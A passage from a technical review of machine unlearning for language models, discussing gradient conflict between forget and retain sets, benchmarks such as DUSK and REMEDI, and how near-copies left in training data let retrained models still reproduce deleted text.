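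Accuracy can fall on subjects that the retain set doesn't cover, as it did on virology. Li and colleagues also used RMU to remove law from Zephyr-7B, using law textbooks as the forget text. Accuracy on professional and international law fell from 56.7% to 27.8%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. Accuracy on jurisprudence, which they had meant to keep, fell from 71.3% to 37.0%. Removing physics lowered accuracy on mathematics by less, from 34.6% to 29.2%.

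### Restated facts and gradient alignment

Consider the newspaper's report of the Tokyo earthquake in the forget set and the encyclopedia's account in the retain set. Let g_f and g_r be the gradients of the loss on each. A small change Δ in the parameters changes the two losses by about g_f · Δ and g_r · Δ. Ordinary training on the encyclopedia takes a step −η g_r, with η the step size, and so changes the loss on the newspaper's report by about

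−η (g_f · g_r)

If the inner product g_f · g_r is positive, training only on the encyclopedia also makes the model better at predicting the newspaper's report, and gradient ascent on that report raises the encyclopedia's loss by η (g_f · g_r). If the inner product is zero, the two updates do not interfere, at least for small steps.

If the two documents are exact copies, their gradients are identical. For documents that only partly overlap, suppose that the gradients have equal length and cosine similarity s, and ignore all other documents. With 100 forget documents, 1,000 retain documents and λ = 1, the loss on the newspaper's account rises in proportion to 0.01 − 0.001s, so the encyclopedia barely slows the increase. The loss on the encyclopedia's account changes in proportion to 0.01s − 0.001. The model therefore gets worse at predicting that account, which is in the retain set, whenever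 s exceeds 0.1, which is only a slight alignment. Adding retain documents that state the same fact would raise this threshold, and adding such documents to the forget set would lower it.

In *How Hard Can It Be?*, Chen, Niu and colleagues (2026) measure how hard unlearning will be by the inner product of the average gradients on the retain and forget sets, κ = g_r · g_f. They look for the small step, of length at most R, that does the least harm to the retain set while raising the forget loss by at least Q. They prove that, for gradients of fixed length, this minimum harm never falls as κ rises. They also derive the value of κ above which every step that meets both constraints harms the retain set.

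Their condition is easier to read in terms of angles. The largest increase in forget loss that a step of length R can achieve is R‖g_f‖. Let q be the required increase as a share of that maximum. Harm is then unavoidable only if

s > √(1 − q²)

For q = 0.5, which roughly matches their usual settings, the limit is a cosine of 0.87, or an angle of about 30 degrees between the gradients. For q = 0.9, it is 0.44, or 64 degrees. A moderate overlap therefore still allows a step that does no harm to the retain set on average, if the method searches for one and doesn't forget too fast. The plain combined objective doesn't include this search, but HAMU, the algorithm that Chen and colleagues built on this result, performs it at every iteration, much as gradient projection methods do.

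The measure, κ, was tested on an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. To vary how much the forget set resembled the rest of the data, its contents ranged from all the images of one class to a random mixture of all classes. The estimated κ rose almost linearly with the proportion of mixed-in images (correlation of at least 0.986). When three quarters of the forget set was mixed, gradient ascent made the model worse on both the forget and retain sets, and fine-tuning on the retain set made it better on both. Only HAMU achieved a clear gain on one set without a loss on the other, and it too failed when the forget set was fully mixed.

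For text, Chen and colleagues used Llama-2-7B and a version of TOFU in which the retain set either did or did not contain paraphrases of the forget data. The average κ was 0.00061 with paraphrases and 0.00040 without them. Paraphrases increased κ by about half, as expected, but both values are tiny. The gradients were clipped to a length of at most 1, so κ could not exceed 1, and on average the two gradients were close to perpendicular even with paraphrases. Averaging over batches and layers may account for part of this. A random batch of retain text rarely includes a paraphrase of the facts in the forget batch, so averaging could hide a strong conflict over one fact.

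HAMU and the plain combined objective both raised the forget loss and lowered the retain loss on this task, even with the paraphrases. But Chen and colleagues count any rise in forget loss as progress. A model retrained on the paraphrases would still know the facts, so part of that rise probably moves the unlearned model further from the retrained one.

Kazdan and colleagues found that the gradients for a text and its translation are more similar in stronger models. If the same holds for paraphrases, the conflict over restated facts should be worse in stronger models, although no paper in this group compared models of different strength.

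### Why ascent can move away from the retrained model

If the forget set is a random sample of the training data, a retrained model should do about as well on it as on any other new data. Mavrothalassitis, Puigdemont and colleagues (2025), in *Ascent Fails to Forget*, state this as their Lemma 1. For a model retrained without the forget set, the probability that accuracy on the forget set differs from accuracy on the underlying distribution by ε or more is at most

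2 · exp(−2|F|ε²)

With 1,000 forget examples, the retrained model's accuracy on the forget set has at most a 1.3% chance of differing from its test accuracy by five percentage points or more. Lowering accuracy on the forget set well below test accuracy therefore moves the model away from the retrained one. The proof uses Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds how far a sample average strays from its expected value. It holds for any type of model but requires the examples to be independent. If a random split left near-duplicates of forget documents in the retain set, the retrained model would do better on the forget set than on new text, and gradient ascent would move the model even further from the retrained one.

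The News half of MUSE roughly fits this case because its split is random. The lemma does not apply to forgetting an entire class or one person's records.

Their second lemma covers forget sets that are not random, in a model simple enough to solve exactly. It is a form of logistic regression with an exponential loss and a ridge penalty, which pulls every weight towards zero with strength μ. The data fall into groups, and each group has its own feature and therefore its own weight. Suppose that feature j occurs in |R_j| of the |R| retain examples and |F_j| of the |F| forget examples, always pointing to the same label. Let |D| = |R| + |F|. The weight on the feature is then

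original model: W((|R_j| + |F_j|) / (μ|D|))

retrained model: W(|R_j| / (μ|R|))

descent-ascent: W((|R_j|/|R| − |F_j|/|F|) / μ)

Descent-ascent is the combined objective with λ = 1. W is the Lambert function, which satisfies W(z) · exp(W(z)) = z. It appears because setting the derivative of the objective to zero gives an equation of the form w = z · exp(−w).

Let |R| = 900, |F| = 100 and μ = 0.1, and suppose that feature j occurs in 90 retain examples and 10 forget examples, which is 10% of each set. The original and retrained weights are both W(1) = 0.567, so removing the forget set should not change the weight. In the formula for descent-ascent, however, the two shares cancel, so the weight becomes W(0) = 0 and the model loses a feature that 90 retain examples support. As with the shared document, this happens because each forget example counts nine times as much as each retain example,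 so 10 forget examples cancel 90 retain examples.

The next table keeps the 90 retain examples and varies the number of forget examples with the feature.

| Forget examples with the feature | Original weight | Retrained weight | Descent-ascent weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.549 | 0.567 | 0.352 |
| 10 | 0.567 | 0.567 | 0 |
| 20 | 0.602 | 0.567 | no finite solution |

With five examples, the feature is rarer in the forget set than elsewhere, so retraining raises its weight slightly while descent-ascent lowers it a great deal. Every step moves the weight away from its retrained value, so stopping early doesn't help. Mavrothalassitis and colleagues emphasise this case. With 20 examples, descent-ascent starts by moving the weight towards the retrained value of 0.567, but it passes that value and never settles. Stopping early could work here if one knew when to stop. The claim that descent-ascent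 is worse than doing nothing therefore holds only when the feature is no more common in the forget set than in the retain set, and not extremely rare in the forget set.

Further training on the retain set doesn't always repair the damage. Mavrothalassitis and colleagues give a small counterexample with 14 points in four clusters, in which two of the four points in one cluster are to be forgotten. Because the loss is a sum, the two forgotten points exactly cancel the two that remain in that cluster. Descent-ascent therefore behaves as if the cluster were empty and settles on a boundary that misclassifies two of the 12 retained points, whereas retraining misclassifies one. This boundary is a local minimum of the loss, so ordinary training that starts there can't leave it. Changing the weight on the forget term can fix this example, but a similar one exists for every weight.

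They also tested image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, using nine forget sets of 10 to 500 images. Three sets were random, and the other six were picked using a matrix that records how strongly each training image influences the model's predictions on the others. For each method and setting, they trained 100 unlearned models and compared the spread of their predictions with that of 100 retrained models. Most runs either barely changed the model or broke it. For a set of 10 random images, some runs of gradient ascent came close to the retrained models, but only with the right learning rate and stopping point, which can't be identified without retrained models for comparison. They show one set, drawn from the most influential images, on which no run made any progress. Some runs of descent-ascent succeeded on one of the other sets, but they used about a quarter of the compute of retraining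 to remove 0.2% of the data.

These experiments show that ascent is unreliable, but they are weaker evidence about the cause. Mavrothalassitis and colleagues blame the statistical dependence between the forget and retain sets, but they did not vary it while holding the forget set's size and influence fixed. The influential images were harder to forget than the random ones, even though random sets are the ones Lemma 1 covers. Influence on the rest of the model may matter more than resemblance to the retain set.

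### From logistic regression to language models

Lemma 1 applies directly to language models if the forget set is chosen at random and the score is something like accuracy. The net coefficient for an exact copy also holds for any model, since both terms contain the same function of the same parameters. The Lambert solutions may not carry over, because they come from a model in which a single weight carries everything the two sets share. A language model has billions of parameters and can respond differently to a newspaper's wording and an encyclopedia's. Mavrothalassitis and colleagues acknowledge that their proofs don't rule out larger models avoiding the problem, and that it is still unclear which correlations do the most harm.

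The choice of loss also matters. Zhao and colleagues solved the same problem for linear regression with squared error and derived an exact formula, in which the outputs of descent-ascent differ from those of retraining in proportion to the retrained model's errors on the forget data. If the retrained model predicts the forget data perfectly after learning only from the retain data, descent-ascent (with a small enough forget weight) has the same solution as retraining, and the shared content survives. With the exponential loss, the shared feature in the example above vanished. Language-model training is somewhere in between, because its loss is nearly flat, but never completely flat, for text that the model predicts with near certainty.

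The linear theory's formula also contains a term for how closely each retain example resembles the forget data, measured with the retrained model, which predicts which retain examples will be disturbed most. For small image classifiers kept very close to the retrained model, the predicted and actual changes in output on retain examples had correlations of 0.72 to 0.97. On TOFU with Llama-3.2-1B, Zhao and colleagues computed a simplified score for each retain example before unlearning. Its rank correlation with the actual disturbance was between 0.26 and 0.49 for the plain combined objective, NPO and SimNPO. This is clearly better than chance but no better than ranking the examples by their loss or gradient length, and the score did not predict how large the disturbance would be.

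### Entanglement inside the model

Similar texts need not have similar gradients, since that depends on how the model represents their content. Interpretability researchers use the term *entanglement* for a network's use of the same internal structure for two bodies of knowledge, and have long suspected that it makes unlearning more damaging. Earlier studies varied the data or the unlearning method, which left the model's role uncertain. Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, kept both fixed and varied the model.

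The experiment used six language models of 254 million parameters, trained on the same English Wikipedia text of about 3.7 billion tokens. The forget set was every article that Wikipedia's topic classifier labels as biology, about 3.7% of the tokens. The retain set excluded articles on medicine, chemistry and earth science, which were used only to measure damage to neighbouring subjects.

To vary the entanglement, they reserved one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 hidden units in each layer for biology. Under selective gradient masking, biology articles update only these reserved components, and the model processes a tenth of the other articles with those components switched off. The six models used this technique for the last 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of their training. Three measures confirmed that the internal representations of biology and other text moved further apart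 as the share of training that used masking rose, with the largest change between 40% and 60%.

They then ran three unlearning methods on every model, with several settings and five random seeds each, and compared how much the retain loss had risen once the forget loss had risen by 0.4. With a weighted form of gradient ascent, the least entangled models had about a quarter of the retain damage of the most entangled one. The ratio was similar with RMU, although the damage was very small in all six models, and the model with 20% masking did as well as the least entangled ones. With a third method, which trains on the retain set while moving the parameters away from their original values, the damage was only 1.3 times lower in the least entangled models, and the error ranges overlapped. On medicine, chemistry and earth science, the ranking of the models was the same for the other two methods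 but unclear for RMU.

The data and the method were the same for all six models, so data overlap alone can't explain a fourfold difference in damage. A score computed only from the forget and retain texts, such as an n-gram count, therefore can't predict the harm to a particular model. Overlap may still be the original cause of the damage, since ordinary training on related texts produces entangled models.

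It is less clear from the experiment which property of the model is responsible, because, as Wybitul and colleagues point out, their training procedure may have changed more than entanglement. The obvious candidate is the location of the knowledge. Selective gradient masking was designed to gather knowledge of one subject in a small set of parameters, and unlearning might do less damage simply because the biology knowledge is concentrated there. The unlearning methods received no information about which parameters these were, which makes this explanation less likely but doesn't exclude it. The models are also very small by current standards.

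A less entangled model would not help with exact copies, because a document produces the same activations and the same gradient whichever set it came from. Less entanglement helps only with related texts and restated facts, and even then, a model that kept a newspaper's account of an earthquake entirely separate from an encyclopedia's would have to store the same event twice.

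## What happens to facts that both sets state

Jeung and colleagues built DUSK to test whether existing methods remove facts that appear only in the forget set and keep those that appear in both sets. They used invented facts so they would know which documents the model had learned each one from.

### The DUSK experiment

GPT-4 wrote 20 question-answer pairs about each of the 120 invented professors, on details such as birthplace, office number and favourite theorem. It then turned each professor's answers into five biographies of at least 300 words each, written as a career timeline, a magazine feature, an interview, a news report and a list. GPT-4 was told not to add facts, so the five versions contain the same facts in different styles. For example, all five biographies of Professor Tadao Miyashimizu give the professor's hobby as ikebana, or Japanese flower arranging.

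Each document has one biography of each of the 60 shared professors, written in that document's style, and all five versions of the biography of each of the 12 professors who appear only in that document. Half of its 120 biographies are therefore about shared professors, and one pass over the corpus includes five biographies of every professor.

Jeung and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on all five documents and then tried to remove one of them. They trained the reference model on the other four. With K_f and K_r again standing for the knowledge in the forget and retain sets, they tested three groups of facts:

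- *Unique forget knowledge* (K_f without K_r) covers the 12 professors who appear only in the forgotten document. This score should fall.
- *Shared knowledge* (K_f ∩ K_r) covers the 60 professors in all five documents. This score should stay where it was.
- *Unique retain knowledge* (K_r without K_f) covers the 48 professors who appear only in one of the other documents. This score should also stay.

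The score is ROUGE-L, which measures the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both the model's answer and the correct answer. Most correct answers are a word or two long, so a score out of 100 is roughly the percentage of questions the model gets right.

Six of the nine configurations use gradient ascent or NPO, each applied alone, with ordinary training on the retain set, or with a KL penalty that keeps the model's predictions on the retain set close to the original ones. The seventh is RMU. The last two, the task vector method and TAU (task arithmetic for unlearning), do arithmetic on the parameters. The task vector method fine-tunes the model further on the forget set and subtracts the resulting parameter change from the original model. TAU first applies gradient ascent to the passages the model has memorized best, then does a similar subtraction.

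Each run stopped after the first pass in which the score for unique retained facts fell below 70. Jeung and colleagues revised the paper twice in the ten days after its release in May 2025, and the third version gives these results:

| Model | Passes | Unique forget facts | Shared facts | Unique retained facts | Forget-set wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | – | 83.8 | 98.6 | 88.7 | 63.8 |
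| Retrained reference | – | 5.2 | 98.3 | 84.8 | 35.5 |
| Gradient ascent | 3 | 24.3 | 50.7 | 52.5 | 22.5 |
| Gradient ascent + retain training | 3 | 38.2 | 63.7 | 63.6 | 26.3 |
| Gradient ascent + KL | 3 | 24.9 | 56.2 | 57.4 | 27.1 |
| NPO | 3 | 43.0 | 73.4 | 69.6 | 40.5 |
| NPO + retain training | 4 | 27.1 | 54.4 | 51.1 | 29.9 |
| NPO + KL | 4 | 30.4 | 52.7 | 52.8 | 29.7 |
| RMU | 30 | 55.1 | 74.0 | 64.0 | 44.5 |
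| Task vector | 4 | 35.3 | 62.4 | 69.1 | 33.3 |
| TAU | 1 | 27.5 | 33.5 | 50.7 | 12.5 |

The reference model scores very low on facts about the 12 forgotten professors and very high on the shared facts. None of the methods comes close to that. Gradient ascent loses about half of the shared facts and still scores nearly five times as high as the reference on the facts it should have removed. NPO loses fewer shared facts but still scores 43.0 on the facts it should have removed. TAU loses two thirds of the shared facts and removes slightly less of what it should than gradient ascent does.

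The last column measures how much of the forget document's wording the model reproduces when given the start of a passage. After unlearning with seven of the nine methods, the model reproduces less of the wording than the reference model does, but with all nine it retains more of the unique facts. NPO closes 82% of the gap between the original model and the reference on wording, but only 52% on unique facts. Gradient ascent leaves the model reproducing less of the wording than the reference does, and closes 76% of the gap on unique facts.

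Models therefore lose the wording of a text before they lose its facts, although the two measures are not quite comparable. A long continuation loses most of its overlap with the original text as soon as it diverges, whereas a short answer is either right or wrong. A model that writes nonsense also gets a low wording score without having forgotten anything in particular, which may partly explain TAU's score of 12.5.

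RMU scored −98.6 on another test, a membership inference attack, which uses a model's probabilities to guess whether a text was in its training data. The original model scores −100 on this scale and the reference scores 0, so the attack could still recognise the forget document almost as easily as before, even though the model had lost a quarter of its score on shared facts.

### How much of the loss comes from sharing

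Jeung and colleagues point out that most methods damage shared facts more than unique retained ones, which they attribute to the overlap with the forget set. But the difference is small for most methods. Gradient ascent keeps 51% of the original score on shared facts and 59% on unique retained facts. NPO keeps 74% and 78%, while RMU reverses the order, with 75% and 72%. The gap is wide only for the two methods that subtract parameter changes. The task vector method keeps 63% and 78%, and TAU keeps 34% and 57%. A wider gap is plausible for these two because the change they subtract comes from training on the whole forget document, including the shared facts.

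For the other seven methods, most of the loss looks like general damage to the model's recall of all facts about the invented professors. Even the small remaining gap is uncertain, because the questions may not be equally hard. The reference model scored 98.3 on shared facts and only 84.8 on unique retained ones, even though each training pass included four biographies of each shared professor and five of every other professor.

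The damage was mostly limited to the professors. Across six general benchmarks, the reference model averaged 40.6 and the unlearned models between 35.8 and 40.3. *Forgetting Has Neighbors* (2026) derives a similar pattern for gradient ascent in linear regression, where the excess error compared with retraining is concentrated on retained examples whose representations align with that of the forgotten one. In language models, *What Should LLMs Forget* found that answers to retained questions deteriorated more when the questions were closer to the forget set in the model's representations. All the professors in DUSK have the same 20 kinds of attribute, so their representations are probably close together whether or not they appear in the forgotten document. That would explain why a fact suffers only slightly more damage when both sets state it.

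### The stopping rule and the invented corpus

The stopping rule was meant to compare the methods at similar levels of retained knowledge, but a single pass can overshoot the threshold by a lot. Final scores on facts unique to the retain set range from 50.7 to 69.6. NPO alone fell to 69.6 after three passes. NPO with retain training was still at 70 or above at that point, so it ran for a fourth pass and fell to 51.1. Its lower score on shared knowledge, 54.4 compared with 73.4 for NPO alone, is therefore not evidence that retain training harms NPO.

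Comparisons are fairer between methods that stopped at similar scores on unique retained facts. NPO and the task vector both ended at about 69, but the task vector removed 8 points more of the target and lost 11 points more of the shared facts. Gradient ascent, TAU and the two NPO versions with a retain term all ended between 50 and 53. These four removed similar amounts of the target, but TAU scored 33.5 on shared facts while the other three scored 50.7 to 54.4. The stopping rule therefore doesn't explain TAU's poor result. It also doesn't explain the general trade-off, because nearly every method lost shared facts as it lost unique ones when Jeung and colleagues tracked the scores over several passes.

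A more serious limit of DUSK is that it tests shared facts at only one level of repetition. Each shared professor has one of the 120 biographies in the forget set and four of the 480 in the retain set, which is 1/120 of each. This experiment weights the two losses equally, so their opposing effects on the facts about a shared professor would cancel exactly if all five biographies affected the model in the same way. A real fact may have one retained source or thousands, which would change the balance, so the DUSK scores can't give a general rate at which shared facts disappear.

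The corpus also leaves out the harder kinds of overlap. Every professor is either entirely shared or entirely unique to one document, so a method could in principle decide what to forget by name. That wouldn't work for the newspaper's sentence about the earthquake, where only the magnitude is unique. The prompt for the biographies also instructed GPT-4 to keep every name and detail exactly as written, so DUSK has no restatements like "the Japanese capital" for Tokyo. The methods did badly even though both simplifications should make the task easier.

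The invented facts may be unusually easy to erase, however, because the model learned them in a short round of fine-tuning. *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (2026) tested eight unlearning methods on models that process both images and text and found that knowledge from pretraining disappeared more slowly than knowledge from fine-tuning. If the same is true of text-only models, widely known shared facts would survive better than DUSK suggests, but the facts a developer wants to remove would also be harder to erase.

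The paper also gives a theoretical reason to expect fine-tuned and pretrained knowledge to behave differently. Restoring the model from before fine-tuning removes fine-tuned knowledge without harming anything the model knew earlier. The paper proves, under certain assumptions, that pretrained knowledge cannot be removed without losing some of the knowledge that should stay. Restoring the earlier model would not work in DUSK because it would also remove the shared facts, which the model learned in the same fine-tuning as the target.

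### Patients who resemble each other

*REMEDI* (Sharma, Chunchu and colleagues, 2026) uses real hospital records to test overlap. The records come from MIMIC-III, a database of de-identified intensive-care patients. Two small biomedical language models, BioLinkBERT and BioBERT, use the notes available at admission to predict which of ten common diagnoses apply. The ordinary forget sets are random samples of records. In the overlapping sets, half of the records resemble retained ones, for example in demographic profile or admission timing. This overlap is looser than in DUSK, since no fact about a forgotten patient has to appear in another patient's record.

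The table shows each model's macro-F1 on new records. F1 combines the share of predicted diagnoses that are correct with the share of actual diagnoses that the model finds. Macro-F1 is the average F1 across the ten diagnoses, and a perfect score is 1.

| Method | BioLinkBERT, ordinary | BioLinkBERT, overlapping | BioBERT, ordinary | BioBERT, overlapping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained reference | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.57 |
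| Gradient ascent | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| Gradient ascent + retain training | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| Adversarial unlearning | 0.52 | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.07 |
| Adversarial + weight protection | 0.53 | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.08 |
| Bad Teacher | 0.47 | 0.48 | 0.45 | 0.42 |
| SCRUB | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.56 | 0.58 |

(For the ordinary sets, the published table labels the gradient ascent row as the version with retain training, which is evidently a slip.)

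Adversarial unlearning, which raises the loss on forgotten records while training on perturbed copies of them, does much worse on the overlapping set. Bad Teacher trains the model to imitate a weak model on forgotten records and a strong one on retained records. SCRUB pushes the model's predictions away from the original ones on forgotten records and preserves its behaviour on retained ones. Both methods use retained records, as does gradient ascent with retain training, and the scores of all three hardly change.

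The comparison doesn't show that retain data protects a model against overlap, because the ordinary forget set has 64 records and the overlapping one has 128. Sharma and colleagues report that adversarial unlearning deteriorates as ordinary forget sets grow, so size alone might explain the drop. A difference of 0.05 may also be noise, since the reference score for BioLinkBERT fell by that much, from 0.63 to 0.58, even though neither forget set contains more than 0.5% of the training records.

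The methods also had little to remove. Before unlearning, BioLinkBERT scored 0.63 on the ordinary forget set, and the retrained model scored 0.62. The membership attack identified the forgotten records with at most 53% accuracy on the original models, barely better than guessing. Sharma and colleagues say they kept each method's checkpoint with the lowest validation score, which would favour the most damaged version of the model. On this evidence, it is hard to say whether overlap between patients makes unlearning harder.

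### Facts with a common subject or answer

Two facts can overlap only in part. "Paris is the capital of France" shares its subject, France, with a fact about France's population, and its answer, Paris, with the birthplace of anyone born there. *The Silence of the Facts* (Borisiuk, Savchenko and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the student workshop of the computational linguistics conference ACL, measures how forgetting one such fact affects the other. The researchers ranked 11,600 questions based on Wikidata, a public database of facts, by how often people view the subject's Wikipedia page. They fine-tuned models on all of the questions, then tried to remove either the most popular or the rarest facts and tested the retained facts that shared a subject or an answer with a forgotten one.

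The table shows ROUGE-L scores out of 100 for Llama-3.1-8B after an attempt to remove 10% of the facts. Before unlearning, all the scores were between 96 and 100.

| Facts to forget | Method | Forgotten facts | Same subject | Same answer | All retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare | Gradient ascent | 63.3 | 83.6 | 76.5 | 86.7 |
| Rare | Gradient ascent + retain training | 85.2 | 97.3 | 97.9 | 97.8 |
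| Rare | NPO | 76.3 | 95.2 | 91.7 | 93.6 |
| Rare | RMU | 72.6 | 51.8 | 59.7 | 62.2 |
| Popular | Gradient ascent | 19.1 | 31.8 | 56.4 | 40.9 |
| Popular | Gradient ascent + retain training | 99.8 | 100.0 | 98.8 | 99.0 |
| Popular | NPO | 41.1 | 77.3 | 83.4 | 83.1 |
| Popular | RMU | 88.2 | 38.9 | 69.6 | 59.6 |

When the forgotten facts are popular, retained facts about the same subjects degrade more than other retained facts. The extra loss is 6 points with NPO, 9 with gradient ascent and 21 with RMU. Retained facts that share an answer with the forgotten facts show no extra loss, and with gradient ascent and RMU they do better than average. The pattern is less regular when the forgotten facts are rare. With gradient ascent, for example, the extra loss is 10 points for facts with a shared answer and only 3 for facts with a shared subject. The subject scores are less certain because only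 about 200 retained questions share a subject with each forget set, while about 1,700 share an answer.

Borisiuk and colleagues conclude that popular facts are harder to remove and that removing them does more collateral damage. The results for Llama do not clearly support this. At the same settings, gradient ascent and NPO removed far more of the popular facts than of the rare ones, so one would expect more damage. In a separate test with 15% of the facts and several learning rates, two NPO runs ended with almost equal forgetting and about the same damage. One cut the score on rare facts to 4.7 and left the retained facts at 18.7, while the other cut the score on popular facts to 5.9 and left the retained facts at 22.3.

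The results for Gemma 7B, an open model from Google, fit their conclusion better. All four methods left its score on popular facts at 74 or higher, from a starting 91, and cut its score on rare facts from 46 to between 25 and 32.

Popularity is also confounded with when the model learned the facts. Before fine-tuning, the Llama model scored 53.6 on the most popular 15% of facts and 5.1 on the rarest 15%, so it already knew many of the popular facts from pretraining and learned nearly all of the rare ones in fine-tuning. The Gemma results are consistent with *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?*, which found that pretrained knowledge disappears more slowly. On Llama, two methods removed more of the popular facts and two removed more of the rare ones.

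### If the aim is to remove a capability

All of these experiments count the loss of retained facts as damage. If the facts about DUSK's professors were instead steps in making a pathogen, the shared ones would have to be removed too. The reference model's 98.3 would then be a failure, and among the unlearning methods, TAU's 33.5 would be the best result and RMU's 74.0 the worst. The other two columns would be read the same way, since facts found only in the forget set should still be removed and those found only in the retain set should be kept.

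Gradient ascent would also fail under this aim. It scores 50.7 on the shared facts and 52.5 on the unique retained ones, so it hardly separates dangerous knowledge from harmless knowledge. TAU separates them somewhat better, but it still correctly answers about a third of the questions about shared facts and has lost more than two fifths of its original score on the unique retained ones. DUSK is also a poor simulation of this aim, because four of the nine configurations train directly on retained text that contains the shared facts or preserve the model's predictions for that text. A developer who wanted those facts gone would first have to remove them from the retain set.

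The meaning of scores on facts that share a subject also depends on what the request covered. After gradient ascent on popular facts, the Llama model scored 31.8 on other facts about the same subjects. That is severe damage if the request covered only the listed facts, but too little forgetting if it covered everything about those subjects.

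## How copies left in the retained data keep knowledge alive

In DUSK and similar experiments, models lost facts that they should have kept. Unlearning can also fail to remove a text because the forget set lists only some of its copies. Suppose a developer deletes the newspaper's earthquake article from the training data but misses a reprint with a new headline. A model retrained on the remaining data can still learn to recite most of the article. An unlearning method with a retain term has the same problem if the reprint is in its retain set.

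Retraining a model from scratch without the deleted text gives the cleanest measurement of how much knowledge of that text survives, because the model can only have learned that knowledge from the rest of the data.

### Retraining after deletion

Liu and colleagues ran this test on models with the GPT-2 architecture, in four sizes up to 2.8 billion parameters. They trained each model on 33.6 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages. They then gave each model the first 25 tokens of every training document and recorded each sequence for which it produced the next 25 exactly. The smallest model completed 76,648 sequences and the largest 175,813.

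Next, they deleted these sequences from the data and trained a new model of the same size from scratch. The weakest filter deleted only exact 50-token copies. The stronger ones deleted any 50-token window that shared a run of 20, 10 or 5 tokens with one of the sequences. The table shows the share of sequences that the retrained models still completed word for word.

| Filter | Training tokens deleted (approx.) | 304M model | 774M model | 1.6B model | 2.8B model |
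|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copies | 0.05% | 47.9% | 40.1% | 40.1% | 40.7% |
| Shared 20-token runs | 0.6% | 9.8% | 9.2% | 8.0% | 8.7% |
| Shared 10-token runs | 1.6% | 4.0% | 3.0% | 2.6% | 2.5% |
| Shared 5-token runs | 31% | 1.8% | 1.3% | 1.1% | 1.0% |

After exact deletion, the three larger models still completed about 40% of the sequences. The 10-token filter reduced this to 4% or less while removing only 1.6% of the training data. Going from 10 tokens to 5 lowered the completion rate by another 1.5 to 2.3 percentage points but removed nearly a third of the corpus.

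Liu and colleagues got the 40% figure by testing only sequences that the first model had memorized, so it doesn't apply to ordinary documents. Models mostly memorize text that occurs many times, and such text is also the most likely to have altered copies. Deletion would probably work much better for a page that occurs once. The figure is more relevant to famous texts, such as song lyrics, which people are also likely to want removed.

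The test also measures only recitation. A retrained model that can't complete a passage may still be able to state every fact in it, having learned them from other pages, so the 1% in the last row doesn't estimate how much knowledge remains.

### Near-copies and patterns

Liu and colleagues looked for the source of the surviving completions by picking two at random for each of the three weaker filters and searching the training data for passages within 20 token edits of each one. They found near-duplicates for all six. One survivor quotes the Sixth Amendment to the US Constitution. Of two remaining copies, one lacks the comma after "In all criminal prosecutions" and the other has an ellipsis in place of "speedy and public". Either difference prevents a 50-token match. Liu and colleagues explain that they used such a small sample because the search is computationally demanding.

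Other evidence suggests that such small changes hardly reduce memorization. In a precursor to their 2026 experiment with altered passages, Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2024), in *Mosaic Memory*, measured how well a model's loss distinguished 100-token passages it had trained on from unseen ones. Guessing would score 0.5 and perfect separation would score 1. Ten exact copies of a passage gave a score of 0.90, and a single copy gave 0.59. When nine of the ten copies had four tokens replaced, the score was 0.87, so the altered copies provided about 90% of the gain from nine more exact copies. With 32 tokens replaced, the score was 0.68, and they provided about 29% of that gain.

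Shilov and colleagues also looked for near-copies in The Pile, a widely used training corpus. Almost 30% of the repeated sequences had at least one near-copy with four or fewer tokens replaced, and 10% had as many near-copies as exact copies.

Near-copies explain only some of the survivors. Under the strongest filter, most survivors are simple patterns that a model can continue from the prompt alone, such as the alphabet, the ten times table and pages that repeat their own title. These completions are harmless, and no amount of deletion would prevent them.

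A numbered list of US presidents with their terms of office, which the retrained model still completed after the 5-token filter, is harder to classify. The model correctly supplied the dates for Thomas Jefferson and James Madison. A pattern explains the numbering but not the dates, which the model probably learned from pages that give them in other words or another format. If so, it rebuilt the deleted list word for word from restated facts.

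### The replication

Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025), in *Train Once, Answer All*, repeated the exact-deletion test as one of ten experiments in a single training run. They picked 1,000 sequences that OLMo-2-1B, an open model with 1.5 billion parameters, could complete in the same 25-token test. They then replaced every training sequence that contained an exact copy of one and trained a new model from scratch on 210 billion tokens. The new model still completed 74.4% of the 1,000 sequences.

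This is far more than the 40% that Liu and colleagues found. The choice of text may explain part of the difference, because many of the memorized sequences were software licences and website boilerplate, which come in many versions that differ only in a name or a year. The new model also trained on about six times as many tokens.

The effect of deletion is even smaller than the drop from 100% to 74.4% suggests, because some of that drop would have occurred anyway. Bordt and Pawelczyk chose the sequences at one checkpoint of the original model, which completed fewer of them at other stages of training.

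Bordt and Pawelczyk ran ten experiments in one training run, so another experiment could have put the deleted text back and spoiled the test. To rule this out, they searched the other nine experiments' data for that text. All ten experiments together changed only 1.8% of the training tokens.

### Why a retrained model can still know the target

Each of these retrained models counts as a reference model, so even an unlearning method that matched one perfectly would leave a model that outputs a large share of the deleted text. Liu and colleagues therefore warn that unlearning alone may not stop a model from producing a particular sequence.

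In *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026) distinguish removing the influence of training examples from removing a capability. Let D be the training data, S the forget set, and S_full all the examples in D that express the target capability. Removing the influence of S, which they call untraining, means matching a model trained on D without S. Removing the capability, for which they would reserve the word "unlearning", means matching a model trained on D without S_full. The two goals coincide only if S contains all of S_full.

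What retraining removes depends on how much similar data is left. In one example, the forget set from a dataset of shapes contains two circles and a star. The retrained model still recognises the deleted circles because many other circles remain, but it gets the deleted star wrong because few stars remain.

A measure that Triantafillou and colleagues take from earlier work on memorization puts a number on this. For a training example i, the memorization score is

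mem(i) = Pr[correct on i, trained on D] − Pr[correct on i, trained on D without i]

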